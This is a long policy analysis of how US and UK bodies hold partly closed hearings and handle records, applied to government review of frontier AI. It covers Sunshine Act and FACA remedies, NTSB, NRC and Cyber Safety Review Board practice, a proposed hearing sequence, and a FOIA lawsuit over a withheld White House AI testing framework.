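A court challenge works best after the meeting. If the agency gave only the minimum notice, someone who sues beforehand has a week at most, while the agency normally has 30 days to answer the complaint. The plaintiff would so have to ask for an emergency order, and the judge would have no transcript to read. The written explanation would be the main evidence of what the agency planned to discuss, which is another reason to insist on a detailed one.

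A plaintiff who wins can get an order to release the transcript, an injunction against future violations and, if the court agrees, legal fees. The court can make a plaintiff pay the government's costs only if the suit was mainly frivolous or meant to cause delay. Common Cause won an order to release transcripts in its 1982 case over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget meetings.

A court that hears only a Sunshine Act claim can't overturn what the agency decided in a closed meeting. A court already reviewing the decision under another law could consider a Sunshine Act violation, but ACUS reports that no court has ever reversed an agency action because of one. If a commission improperly closed a session and voted to let a developer release a risky model, the decision would almost certainly stand, though the public might find out a year later why the members voted as they did.

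There is a good argument for keeping the remedy this limited. If the commission had ordered hospitals to repair their software, overturning the order because of a faulty notice would make patients suffer for the commission's mistake. But because the remedy is weak, an agency risks little by closing a meeting first and defending the closure later, particularly when the information will be stale by the time a judge reads it. Congress could let a court order a new public discussion and vote while leaving the original decision in force. This would burden the agency without removing anyone's protection.

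### Other ways to get the record

A journalist who misses the 60-day deadline can still request the transcript under FOIA. The Sunshine Act's exemptions govern that request, so the agency can't use FOIA's additional protection for internal deliberations. The act also doesn't authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress, so a congressional committee could ask for the full transcript of a closed session on AI.

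Challenging an advisory committee is less straightforward because FACA's section on meetings doesn't provide for lawsuits. Plaintiffs usually rely instead on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. Some have won, including in the 1989 challenge to the National Economic Commission's closed meeting. The public can inspect a committee's minutes without filing a FOIA request, but the agency may withhold parts under FOIA's exemptions. If a commission and an advisory committee discussed the same test result, an outsider would probably learn more from the commission's transcript than from the committee's minutes.

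An outsider cannot sue a congressional committee under the Sunshine Act. A member of a House committee can object that the committee conducted a hearing improperly, and can raise the objection again before the full House if the committee mishandled it. That might send a bill back to the committee, but it doesn't help a reporter who was shut out of a hearing that never led to a bill.

### Notice under the proposed AI Risk Board

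The proposed Secure A.I. Development Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would require its AI Risk Board to adopt written procedures "consistent with" the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), including requirements for public notice, records and minutes. Another clause would let the board close sessions "notwithstanding section 1009," the section that contains FACA's own rules on notice, minutes and closure. The bill contains no explanation of how the two clauses fit together.

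| Duty | Ordinary advisory committee | Closed session of the proposed board |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 7 days | Yes, but the bill sets no number of days |
| Reasons in the notice | Must cite a Sunshine Act exemption | Unclear |
| Written decision to close | Required, with reasons | Apparently not required |
| Minutes | Detailed, and certified within 90 days | Yes, but the bill doesn't specify their contents |
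| Public access to minutes | Yes, except for parts exempt under FOIA | Unclear without a FOIA request |

A lawyer for the Commerce Department could argue that "notwithstanding" overrides all of section 1009 whenever the board closes a session. The duty to adopt notice and minutes procedures applies "unless otherwise specified," and the lawyer might add that the closure clause specifies otherwise. An opponent would answer that the closure clause covers only who may attend. It doesn't mention notice or minutes, so a board can obey both clauses by announcing a closed session and keeping minutes of it.

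The opponent has the better argument on notice and minutes. The duty to provide for them is in the bill itself, so it would still apply even if section 1009 did not. Because the board's procedures must be consistent with FACA as a whole, seven days would be the natural period to adopt.

The public is less certain to learn why a session is closed. GSA's regulation requires a committee to cite a Sunshine Act exemption, but some of the board's grounds, such as "threat information," don't exactly match any exemption. The Commerce Secretary would have to determine that one of the bill's grounds applied, but the closure clause doesn't require a written determination. The board could therefore announce a closed session for October 15 without giving a reason.

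This would also make a lawsuit harder, because a challenger who argued that the Secretary never made the determination, or made it about a different discussion, would have no document to show the judge. The bill allows "restricted-access" sessions without saying who may attend, so the board might admit a developer's engineers while excluding independent researchers.

Congress could fix most of this with a short addition to the closure clause. It could require the Secretary to make each determination in writing, state the ground for closure and the part of the session to be closed, and publish the determination with the meeting notice, leaving out only sensitive details. It could also state that section 1009's rules on notice, minutes and public records continue to apply.

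## Closing part of a hearing and publishing the rest

A commission holding a hearing on a frontier AI incident can begin in public, close the hearing for the few items that need secrecy, and reopen it the same afternoon. It can then publish an edited transcript and a summary of what it heard in private. Transport, nuclear and cybersecurity bodies in the United States and public inquiries in the United Kingdom have combined open and secret evidence. Their methods often work, but each has failed in a way that an AI commission should plan for.

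### Public hearings with protected records

Investigative hearings at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) "shall normally be open to the public," according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sessions open to the public* (2015). The board closes a session only to take evidence that is classified or affects national security. The rule doesn't mention trade secrets, so a manufacturer has to protect them another way.

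Manufacturers, airlines and unions take part as "parties" because their staff know things about the equipment that the investigators don't. Before the board revised its rules in 2015, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Powers of chairman of board of inquiry* (2011) required parties to send technical employees instead of lawyers and barred anyone who represented insurers or people claiming compensation. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, a panel of the board's specialists can interview witnesses before the hearing and is then the first to question them in public. In the interviews, staff can find out which answers would reveal something sensitive.

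Parties to an NTSB investigation see much of the evidence before the public does and must keep it confidential. In June 2024 the NTSB penalized Boeing for telling reporters about the investigation of the panel that had blown off a 737 MAX in flight that January. Boeing remained a party but lost access to the investigators' information and the right to question witnesses at the August hearing. An AI commission could use the same penalty, since it hurts the company but investigators can still subpoena the company's evidence. But RAND warned in a 2000 study of the NTSB that parties facing lawsuits have a reason to steer the investigation, and an AI developer would have the same reason.

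The U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* makes the board's records public on request, with exceptions. According to the Code's amendment notes, Congress widened the exception for trade secrets in 2024 to cover the other confidential information described in the Trade Secrets Act. The board can still publish such information to protect health and safety. It normally has to let the company comment privately first, in writing or in a closed session, but the hearing on the accident stays public.

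Cockpit recordings get much stronger protection. The board cannot release the audio, but it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript when it holds a hearing. Under the U.S. Code, a court may admit the recording, or unpublished parts of the transcript, only under seal. Congress banned the release of recordings after Delta flight 1141 crashed in 1988. The crew had joked about the flight attendants' dating habits shortly before takeoff, and the published audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline, according to Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026).

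The protection failed in May 2026, during a two-day hearing on UPS flight 2976. The cargo plane had lost an engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, the previous November, and the crash killed 15 people, including the three pilots. The board made much of the evidence public. *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System* (Ryan, 2026) reports that investigators described video of the engine and its mounting coming off, and that testimony covered maintenance reporting, earlier bearing problems and the design requirements for the mounting. The board also opened its docket, an online file of evidence. *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* (Skores, 2026) reports that the docket held thousands of pages, a transcript of the cockpit recording, and a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in a sound.

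Investigators had made the spectrogram to help identify a high-pitched ringing that began as the plane lifted off. Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, said online that the picture might contain enough information to rebuild the audio. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and says he knows nothing about audio, rebuilt it in about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He did not post his version, but other people posted theirs, and the public could hear the pilots in the last 30 seconds of the flight.

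The NTSB took its entire docket system offline, cutting off access to thousands of investigations. It said in its *Docket Status* notice that it needed to find out how far the problem extended. By May 30 it had restored most dockets, including the one for flight 2976, but 41 were still under review, according to Spokane Public Radio.

Engineers have had methods for turning such a picture back into sound since at least the 1980s, although a spokesperson told Skores that nobody had been aware this was possible. AI reduced the skill and time required, so a file that had been safe in practice became unsafe without anyone changing it. The same could happen with AI evidence. If a commission withheld a working exploit but published the error log from the computer it crashed, a capable model might rebuild the exploit from the log. Before publishing an edited file, the commission should ask testers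 to try to recover what it removed, using the strongest available models. It should also label its files by type so that it can withdraw every spectrogram, for example, without closing the whole archive.

Several people want an NTSB for AI. In September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal investigator with power to compel documents and testimony, and statutory protection for "certain confidential information" (Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published the same month, recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Congress would still have to decide which information to protect. A total ban on publication, like the one on cockpit audio, is easy to apply, but it hides harmless and even flattering material. Manley thought the UPS pilots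 sounded calmer and more professional than they had seemed in the transcript. For AI, a total ban would be a poor rule for test results, but it might suit recordings of engineers talking during an emergency, provided that the commission published a transcript of the relevant parts.

### Access for a few outsiders

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can let selected outsiders see documents that it withholds from the public. A community group that wants to contest a license asks for access and explains why it needs the documents. If the NRC agrees, the group's lawyers and experts promise not to disclose what they read, and a protective order lets them use it only in that case. The hearing board can then close the part of the hearing where witnesses discuss the documents, and the public gets redacted versions of the filings and the decision.

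An AI commission could use a protective order to let a university researcher check a developer's full test records. The public still couldn't read them, but it would know that someone with no stake in the company had looked for mistakes. The main danger is a leak, and the commission may struggle to prove who was responsible. A researcher who later works for a rival would also still remember what she had read. Protective orders in commercial lawsuits often bar experts from certain jobs for a time for this reason.

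The NRC also protects "safeguards information" under Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, a legal category that includes unclassified details of nuclear plants' defenses against sabotage. Congress could pass a similar provision for exploits, which would fill the gap in the Sunshine Act's exemptions.

Outsiders may have no right to this kind of access, however, as the California group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace learned. When Pacific Gas & Electric wanted to store used nuclear fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant, the group objected that the NRC had refused to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit agreed that the NRC could not ignore the subject altogether, and suggested that the agency might hold a limited proceeding to protect sensitive information.

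The NRC's staff then wrote a new assessment, which found no significant environmental effect. They estimated that even the most severe plausible attack would expose the nearest resident to less than 5 rem of radiation, the annual limit for an American nuclear worker. But they kept secret the attack scenarios and the amount of radioactive material each would release, so the group could not check the estimate. The group suspected that the staff had left out a fire that would burn the fuel and its metal casing and spread contamination widely.

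The group asked for a closed hearing to examine the secret material. The NRC refused, reasoning that the risk of sharing it outweighed any benefit "even under protective order." But it gave the group a list of the documents and the legal reason for withholding each one, and appointed an officer to review those reasons.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the NRC's refusal to hold a closed hearing (Thomas, 2011). No statute required one, so the decision was up to the NRC. The court accepted that the agency might have procedures for such a hearing and that the group's lawyer and expert might have the necessary security clearances, but neither point changed the result. It noted that the staff had known about the fire scenario and had assured the commissioners that it did not alter the conclusion.

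The NRC's concern was reasonable, because each extra reader makes a leak more likely and an attack plan stays useful for as long as the building stands. But after the refusal, only the agency's staff and commissioners could test the staff's reasoning. Although the commissioners had promised to act as a check, *Nuclear Agency Weighs Attack Threat at Plants*, a news report reposted by TMIA, described that reasoning as murky even to one of the four commissioners who heard the case.

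The same thing could happen to a researcher who doubts an official finding that a model is safe to release. Legislators who want outsiders to be able to challenge such findings should give at least one cleared expert a right to see the evidence. The agency could refuse access only by stating a reason specific to that expert or to the document requested.

### Private interviews and a public report

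The Cyber Safety Review Board took nearly all its evidence in private and published a report at the end of a review. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to study major cyber incidents, and its members came from government and industry. It had no power to compel anyone to cooperate. The Secretary of Homeland Security exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so it did not have to open its meetings.

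The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known review concerned a 2023 break-in at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China used a stolen signing key, which works like a master key for email accounts, to read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board interviewed 20 organizations, and its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul."

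Private questioning evidently did not make the board timid. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025) credits the review with prompting Microsoft's chief executive to tell all staff to put security ahead of other priorities. Greene helped design the board and later served on it, so he has reason to favor it, but the order to staff was a concrete result.

The report also shows the harm in waiting until the end to inform the public. In September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post about how the hackers had probably obtained the key. That November it admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans. For four months, Microsoft's customers had an explanation that the company and the board both knew was wrong. At a public hearing, they would have learned of the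 error in November. Microsoft might have been less forthcoming in public, but the board could have kept the interviews private and still set a deadline for correcting false public statements. An AI commission should set such a deadline at the start of its review.

Readers also can't check all the evidence. Six of the report's first 16 footnotes contain only the word "Anonymized," including the one for the date when the State Department first noticed the break-in. Other footnotes name Microsoft or the State Department as the source of a fact given at a board meeting. Anonymity may have persuaded some people to talk, but a reader can't tell whether an anonymous fact came from the victim, a rival of Microsoft or an intelligence agency. The board could have given the type of source without the name.

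The Cyber Safety Review Board's next review produced no report. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies, when the Trump administration dismissed the members of every Homeland Security advisory committee in January 2025 (The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*). The department's deputy secretary said in February that it would reinstate the board "at the right time," and four Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, asked for this in May (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board*). As of September 2025, when Greene wrote, the administration had kept the executive order that created the board but had not appointed new members.

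A public hearing would at least have left transcripts of the sessions already held. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) had argued a year earlier that such a body needed protection from changes of government. In 2023 the department had proposed that Congress establish the board by statute (DHS, 2023), which would have made it harder to abolish, though a new administration might still have been able to replace its members. The proposal would also have exempted the board from FACA and the Sunshine Act. A body that works in private should have to publish, at fixed intervals, the facts it has established, so that they aren't lost if its review is stopped.

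Greene also writes that during the response to Salt Typhoon, companies feared that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which managed the board, would give the board whatever they told CISA when asking for help. They were more willing to talk to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies. CAISI could face the same suspicion if its staff tested models under voluntary agreements and also supplied an incident board with evidence. Greene recommends moving the board's staff out of CISA and denying the board any special access to other agencies' investigations. He would also give it a limited power to compel cooperation, which would reduce its dependence on what companies choose to share.

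### Restriction orders and special advocates in the United Kingdom

British public inquiries follow more exact rules for closing part of a hearing. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, the chair must take reasonable steps to let the public attend or watch. Section 19 lets the chair make a restriction order, which can limit attendance at part of the inquiry or the publication of particular evidence. The chair can impose a restriction only if another law requires it, or if the chair thinks it would help the inquiry do its job or is necessary in the public interest.

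The chair has to consider whether secrecy would make it harder to allay public concern, what harm it would prevent, whether someone supplied the information in confidence, and whether openness would cause delay or expense. Harm under the act includes damage to national security and damage from disclosing commercially sensitive information. This would work well for AI hearings, because the chair has to consider the public's concerns as well as the company's, and can restrict access to a single document or hour of testimony.

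The act has two weaknesses that an AI law should avoid. First, it lets a government minister impose restrictions by issuing a notice, even when the inquiry is examining the government. Lord Saville, who led the inquiry into the Bloody Sunday shootings in Northern Ireland, objected in 2005 that this seriously damaged an inquiry's independence. The second weakness is that restrictions on disclosure last indefinitely unless they have an end date or someone later lifts them.

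The inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people, shows that a closed session can reveal errors in an agency's public account. The chair, Sir John Saunders, questioned officers of MI5, the domestic security service, without the victims' families or their lawyers present. MI5 had said publicly that it received two pieces of intelligence about the bomber and did not connect them with terrorism at the time. Saunders reported in 2023 that the officers' testimony showed this account to be inaccurate, and that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity to act. He could not reveal what the intelligence was.

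The families learned that the public account was wrong, which they could not have discovered themselves, but they still had to trust Saunders on how wrong it was. An AI commission that questions a developer in private should likewise compare the answers with the company's public statements and report any conflict, even if it can't publish the details.

British courts use special advocates when a judge needs to consider evidence that one side is not allowed to see. These security-cleared lawyers represent the excluded person's interests in the closed part of the case, and can argue that the evidence is weak or that the government should disclose more of it. Parliament introduced them in immigration cases in 1997 and extended them to civil cases generally in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

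The main objection is that the advocate can't properly consult the client. They can talk freely until the advocate sees the secret material. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the client, and the government can object. Suppose a secret report places a man at a meeting in Leeds on a certain day. He may have been in hospital that day, but the advocate can't ask him. In *Roberts v Parole Board* (2005), Lord Bingham described the problem as taking "blind shots at a hidden target." In 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled in *AF (No 3)* that people under control orders, which severely restricted their movements, must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. Lawyers call a summary that provides this information a gist.

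The objection is stronger in one kind of AI hearing than in another. If a government agency used classified tests to block a model's release, the developer would be in much the same position as the man in Leeds. Its engineers might be the only people who know that the testers had used an outdated version, or had switched off a safeguard that customers always have. The agency should at least tell them which version it tested, under what conditions, and what kind of failure it found. Better still, it could give one of them clearance to see the full results.

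In an investigative hearing, by contrast, the developer usually knows its own secrets and the public is excluded. An advocate for the public needs technical advice, which cleared experts can supply, rather than a client's alibi. The US foreign intelligence surveillance court already has a similar arrangement. It hears the government's applications in secret and can appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy and civil liberties. An advocate might slow a hearing down, and a small commission may not need one for a 45-minute session. She would be most useful when nobody else in the room has a reason to question the claim for secrecy.

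### A sequence for an AI hearing

The commission in the hospital software case, which plans to close its session from noon to 12:45, could use the sequence below.

1. Start in public. Witnesses explain when the developer learned of the flaw, whom it warned and what hospitals should do now. Starting this way puts their account on record before they speak privately. It also invites a familiar evasion, in which a witness answers every hard question by offering to discuss it in closed session. The chair should read out a list of these deferred questions before the public leaves.

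2. Close for named items. At noon the chair repeats the legal ground and states the one subject of the closed session, which is how the flaw works. Only people needed for that subject stay. If a member asks about the developer's finances, the chair saves the question for the afternoon. An independent expert under a protective order can help the members decide whether an answer really needs to be secret.

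3. Return to public session. The chair says who attended, what subjects came up, whether the members decided anything, and which deferred questions a witness can now answer publicly. If the private evidence contradicted the morning's testimony, the witness should correct it immediately. The chair's statement could be as short as this:

> We met in closed session for 41 minutes. The software's maker explained how the flaw works, and our engineers and an independent expert asked questions. We took no votes. This morning the developer's witness said that the flaw affected only old versions of the software. That was wrong, and she will now correct it.

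4. Publish an edited transcript. The open part can appear within days. In the closed part, editors should mark every cut, show roughly how long it is, and give the ground for it. They should remove the steps for exploiting the flaw but keep the questions wherever possible, so that readers can see what the members asked. A person who did not edit the transcript should then try to recover the missing text, using AI models and everything else the commission has published about the case.

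5. Add an unclassified summary. Even an edited transcript can be hard to follow with its most important passages missing. The summary should explain what the closed evidence established and how much the commission relied on it. The developer can point out secrets that the draft would reveal, but it should not control the wording. The independent expert should confirm that the summary is a fair account of the session. If the commission's main finding depends on evidence that it can't summarize, it should say so plainly.

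6. Set a date for review. The commission should add a final date to the review it promised in its notice. It should name the official responsible and publish the result of the review, including the reason for any cut that remains.

The sequence takes staff time, and a mixed session is easier to get wrong than one that is entirely open or closed. A witness may accidentally reveal a secret during the public part. A short delay on the livestream, with a clerk ready to cut the sound, would limit disclosure online, but people in the room would still hear the secret. In an emergency, the commission can hold the closed session first to start a repair, but it should take the public evidence as soon as the repair no longer depends on secrecy.

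## Access to incident reports and test results when no hearing is held

Most government review of frontier AI happens in laboratories and in writing. Engineers test a model, a company files an incident report through a portal, and officials email their conclusions. Open-meeting rules don't cover this work, so outsiders can check it only by getting the records. They have had little success so far. The US government has withheld its entire framework for testing models before release, and California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The European Union lets people request the Commission's documents, but the Commission can probably withhold its AI investigation files.

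### The unpublished federal framework

Executive Order 14409 classified the government's process for measuring models' cyber abilities, but not the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Under the order, the framework covers the government's early access to a model and lets the developer help choose the "trusted partners" who get access next. The order calls for nondisclosure terms to protect what companies provide and does not authorize any licensing requirement.

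Early access can be valuable, as events that month showed. According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the framework, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export-control directive to Anthropic on June 12, and within 90 minutes the company had suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Before lifting the controls on June 30, the government let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5. It did not publish their names or how it chose them.

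On August 3, a White House official said the framework was finished but would not describe its contents. The official added that documents being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the framework the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. They told the companies that the public would not see it. They also said they would hold a public event to promote it, according to Semafor.

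A few details have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would store models in high-security environments, log who used them, and have officials from several offices review them. In September, Axios added that the framework had no public standard for reporting incidents, and that companies still didn't know exactly which models it covered or who would review them.

Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, mentioned it in an interview. He called the process "productive," a claim that nobody outside the process can check.

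Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that people defending the secrecy have given two reasons, national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. The first has some force, because a document that describes how the government stores unreleased models and guards against insiders could help a thief. But that risk justifies cutting only those passages, and is little reason to withhold the steps a developer follows or the criteria for choosing partners. The second reason is weaker, because agencies often publish drafts and revise them later. If each version were dated, readers would know which one they had.

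The critics come from both parties and mostly accept some secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works." In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked President Trump to release the framework. They accepted that he might need to withhold parts of it to protect confidentiality or national security.

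Some objections are practical. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew nothing about. The coalition added that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an essay in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that an evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, which a secret evaluation can't do. That assumes the review is meant to reassure the public. A private review can still give officials early warning, but then a company shouldn't be able to cite it as evidence that its model is safe.

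### CAISI's published tests

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the new order, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times carried the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The sources said Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, and that CAISI kept testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman defended Cairncross's work but did not deny the halt in the remarks the Journal quoted.

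The halt was either partial or short. The website of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists later assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, and guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The center has a new name, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but its job still includes leading unclassified evaluations.

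All three of those later assessments cover Chinese models. The reason may be innocent, since anyone can download and test an open model, whereas American developers give CAISI early access under agreements that protect their secrets. Either way, someone who wants an official opinion of a new American model has to rely on its developer, on the UK institute, or on a comparison in a report about a competing Chinese model.

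Federal technology-transfer law could block a records request for the American test results. FOIA's commercial exemption fits poorly with scores a government laboratory produced itself, but 15 U.S.C. § 3710a has a separate rule for cooperative research and development agreements, under which an agency and an outside partner share work. The agency can withhold commercially sensitive results of that work from FOIA requesters for up to five years, even if its own staff produced them. CAISI has signed such an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. A journalist seeking test results should therefore first request CAISI's agreement with the developer, to find out whether this rule applies.

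### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

The main legal challenge to the secrecy began on August 7, 2026, when Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that had issued the June directive. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for the complete text of the framework and asked who took part, on what terms, and under what legal authority. The group did not request the classified benchmarks or thresholds, which the government had the best reason to protect.

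FOIA gives an agency 20 working days to answer a request but only 10 calendar days to decide whether to expedite it. Protect Democracy had asked the agencies to expedite its request, so it could sue on September 1, before the 20 working days ended. It asked the federal court in Washington to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30 (Protect Democracy, 2026).

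The group gave several reasons for the hurry. Legal protections that supported GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, were due to expire on September 30, and Congress was deciding whether to extend them. Developers were also releasing models every few weeks or months, so each delay meant more reviews under rules the public could not see. FOIA litigation is usually too slow for people trying to influence a current policy.

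The science office answered in mid-September with 132 almost completely redacted pages. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, published samples. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found almost nothing to read apart from the names of two officials.

On September 15, the two sides filed a joint report with the court in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE that the government had given AI companies, the documents naming the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programs. On October 30, ONCD declined to produce key documents despite the September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

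ONCD's letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case in which the D.C. Circuit decided that a requester can't argue about documents without knowing what they are. The fullest account of ONCD's letter and index is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on a small blog. Protect Democracy had already put both documents online. The four agencies withheld all 30 records, totaling 60 pages, in full.

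| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index shows that the framework is only seven pages long, so companies that complained of getting little guidance may have been right. The first message about trusted partners predates the finished framework by five weeks, which means officials were choosing who got early access before they had settled the procedure. The index lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. Its only record on legal authority is a draft order, so either the agencies have no separate legal memo or they read the request narrowly.

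Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and none appears to have followed by early December.

### Testing the four exemptions

The agencies need only one valid exemption to withhold a passage, so Protect Democracy would have to defeat all three exemption claims on a passage of the framework before a judge would order its release.

**Exemption 1** protects properly classified information. In August, the government's spokesman had described the framework as unclassified, and Protect Democracy relied on this in its complaint. A few explanations could reconcile the two positions. The spokesman may have spoken imprecisely. The document may quote a classified threshold, in which case the agencies can withhold that passage but not the ordinary procedure around it. Or someone may have classified the document later. President Obama's order on classification allows this after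 a FOIA request arrives, but only document by document, and the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official must take part in the classification or direct it.

A judge could learn which explanation is right by asking who classified the framework, when, and which paragraphs they classified. The letter warns of "grave damage to national security," which doesn't match the classification order's wording for any of its three levels. This may be careless drafting, but a court should at least know what an agency's judgment was before deferring to it.

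**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute keeps secret. The agencies cite the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which requires officials to withhold "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that others share with the government under the act. An indicator is something like the technical signature of an attack or the details of a vulnerability. That description doesn't obviously fit a procedure the government wrote itself or a list of customers.

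Claims under the first and third exemptions sometimes succeed or fail together. In a case summarized in the Justice Department's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a judge asked the same question under both exemptions, because the statute and the classification rules each protected intelligence sources and methods. The 2015 act protects a different kind of information, so proving that the framework is classified would not prove that it contains threat indicators.

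**Exemption 4** protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the agencies claim it only for the 28 messages. They say they drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This is plausible because companies often keep their customers' names private, but the claim is weaker for any partner that has announced its own access. The claim covers partners' names, but probably not a sentence explaining why the government approved them.

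**Exemption 5** protects documents that a private party couldn't get from the government in a lawsuit. The agencies rely on three privileges:

- The deliberative-process privilege covers advice and drafts that officials write before a decision. It suits the draft order from May but not a finished framework.
- The attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice. The index describes the draft order as including discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, so this claim looks sound too.
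- The presidential communications privilege covers documents that reflect the President's own decision-making and that he believes should stay confidential, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) restated. Unlike the deliberative-process privilege, it can protect final documents.

The dispute over the framework under Exemption 5 is therefore mostly about the third privilege. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told Mitchell that ONCD and the other agencies have no executive privilege and that final decisions like this are "textbook public records." He is probably too confident, because Cairncross's office is part of the Executive Office of the President and the order gave it a role in preparing the framework. But the D.C. Circuit held in *Judicial Watch v. Department of Justice* (2004) that the privilege doesn't cover documents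 that stay within an agency and never reach the President or his immediate advisers.

A closer precedent is *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), about an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had circulated widely within the government. The district court ordered its release because the privilege protects the President's confidential discussions, not final instructions that many officials then follow. Officials shared the AI framework even outside the government, reviewing it with companies that have their own interests. The government could answer that it showed the companies only a summary, or that they had agreed to keep the framework secret. The 2013 decision also doesn't bind other judges, and it wouldn't require the release of properly classified passages.

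Even where an exemption applies, FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado quotes the usual test, under which an agency must disclose non-exempt material unless it is "inextricably intertwined" with exempt material. ONCD claimed in its letter that it could not separate any part of the 60 pages.

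That is hard to believe of the framework. The executive order already lists the subjects it had to cover, so headings such as "confidentiality" or "insider risk" would reveal nothing new. The same goes for the greeting and date of an email, and perhaps for a standard paragraph on what a trusted partner must agree to. The law doesn't require agencies to release isolated, meaningless words, but a seven-page procedure probably contains whole sentences that would explain to a small developer how to apply without helping an attacker.

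The D.C. Circuit requires an agency to justify withholding in "reasonably specific detail." If the explanation is not detailed enough, a judge can read the documents privately, which wouldn't take long for seven pages. The draft order and many of the partners' names will probably stay secret. Withholding all of the framework looks hardest to defend, though courts have accepted explanations with little detail when an agency invoked national security.

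Forms, counts and signed agreements are good things for other requesters to ask for first, because an agency has fewer grounds for withholding them than for withholding email discussions. FOIA also requires agencies to post policy statements they have adopted, without waiting for a request. If the framework is such a statement, the agencies should have posted at least its non-exempt parts in August.

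### Incident reports under state law

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports entirely from the California Public Records Act, so the public has no right to read them. It also exempts developers' summaries of risk from internal use and whistleblowers' reports to the state. The items required in an incident report to Cal OES are not especially technical: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. Developers usually have 15 days to report, but they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

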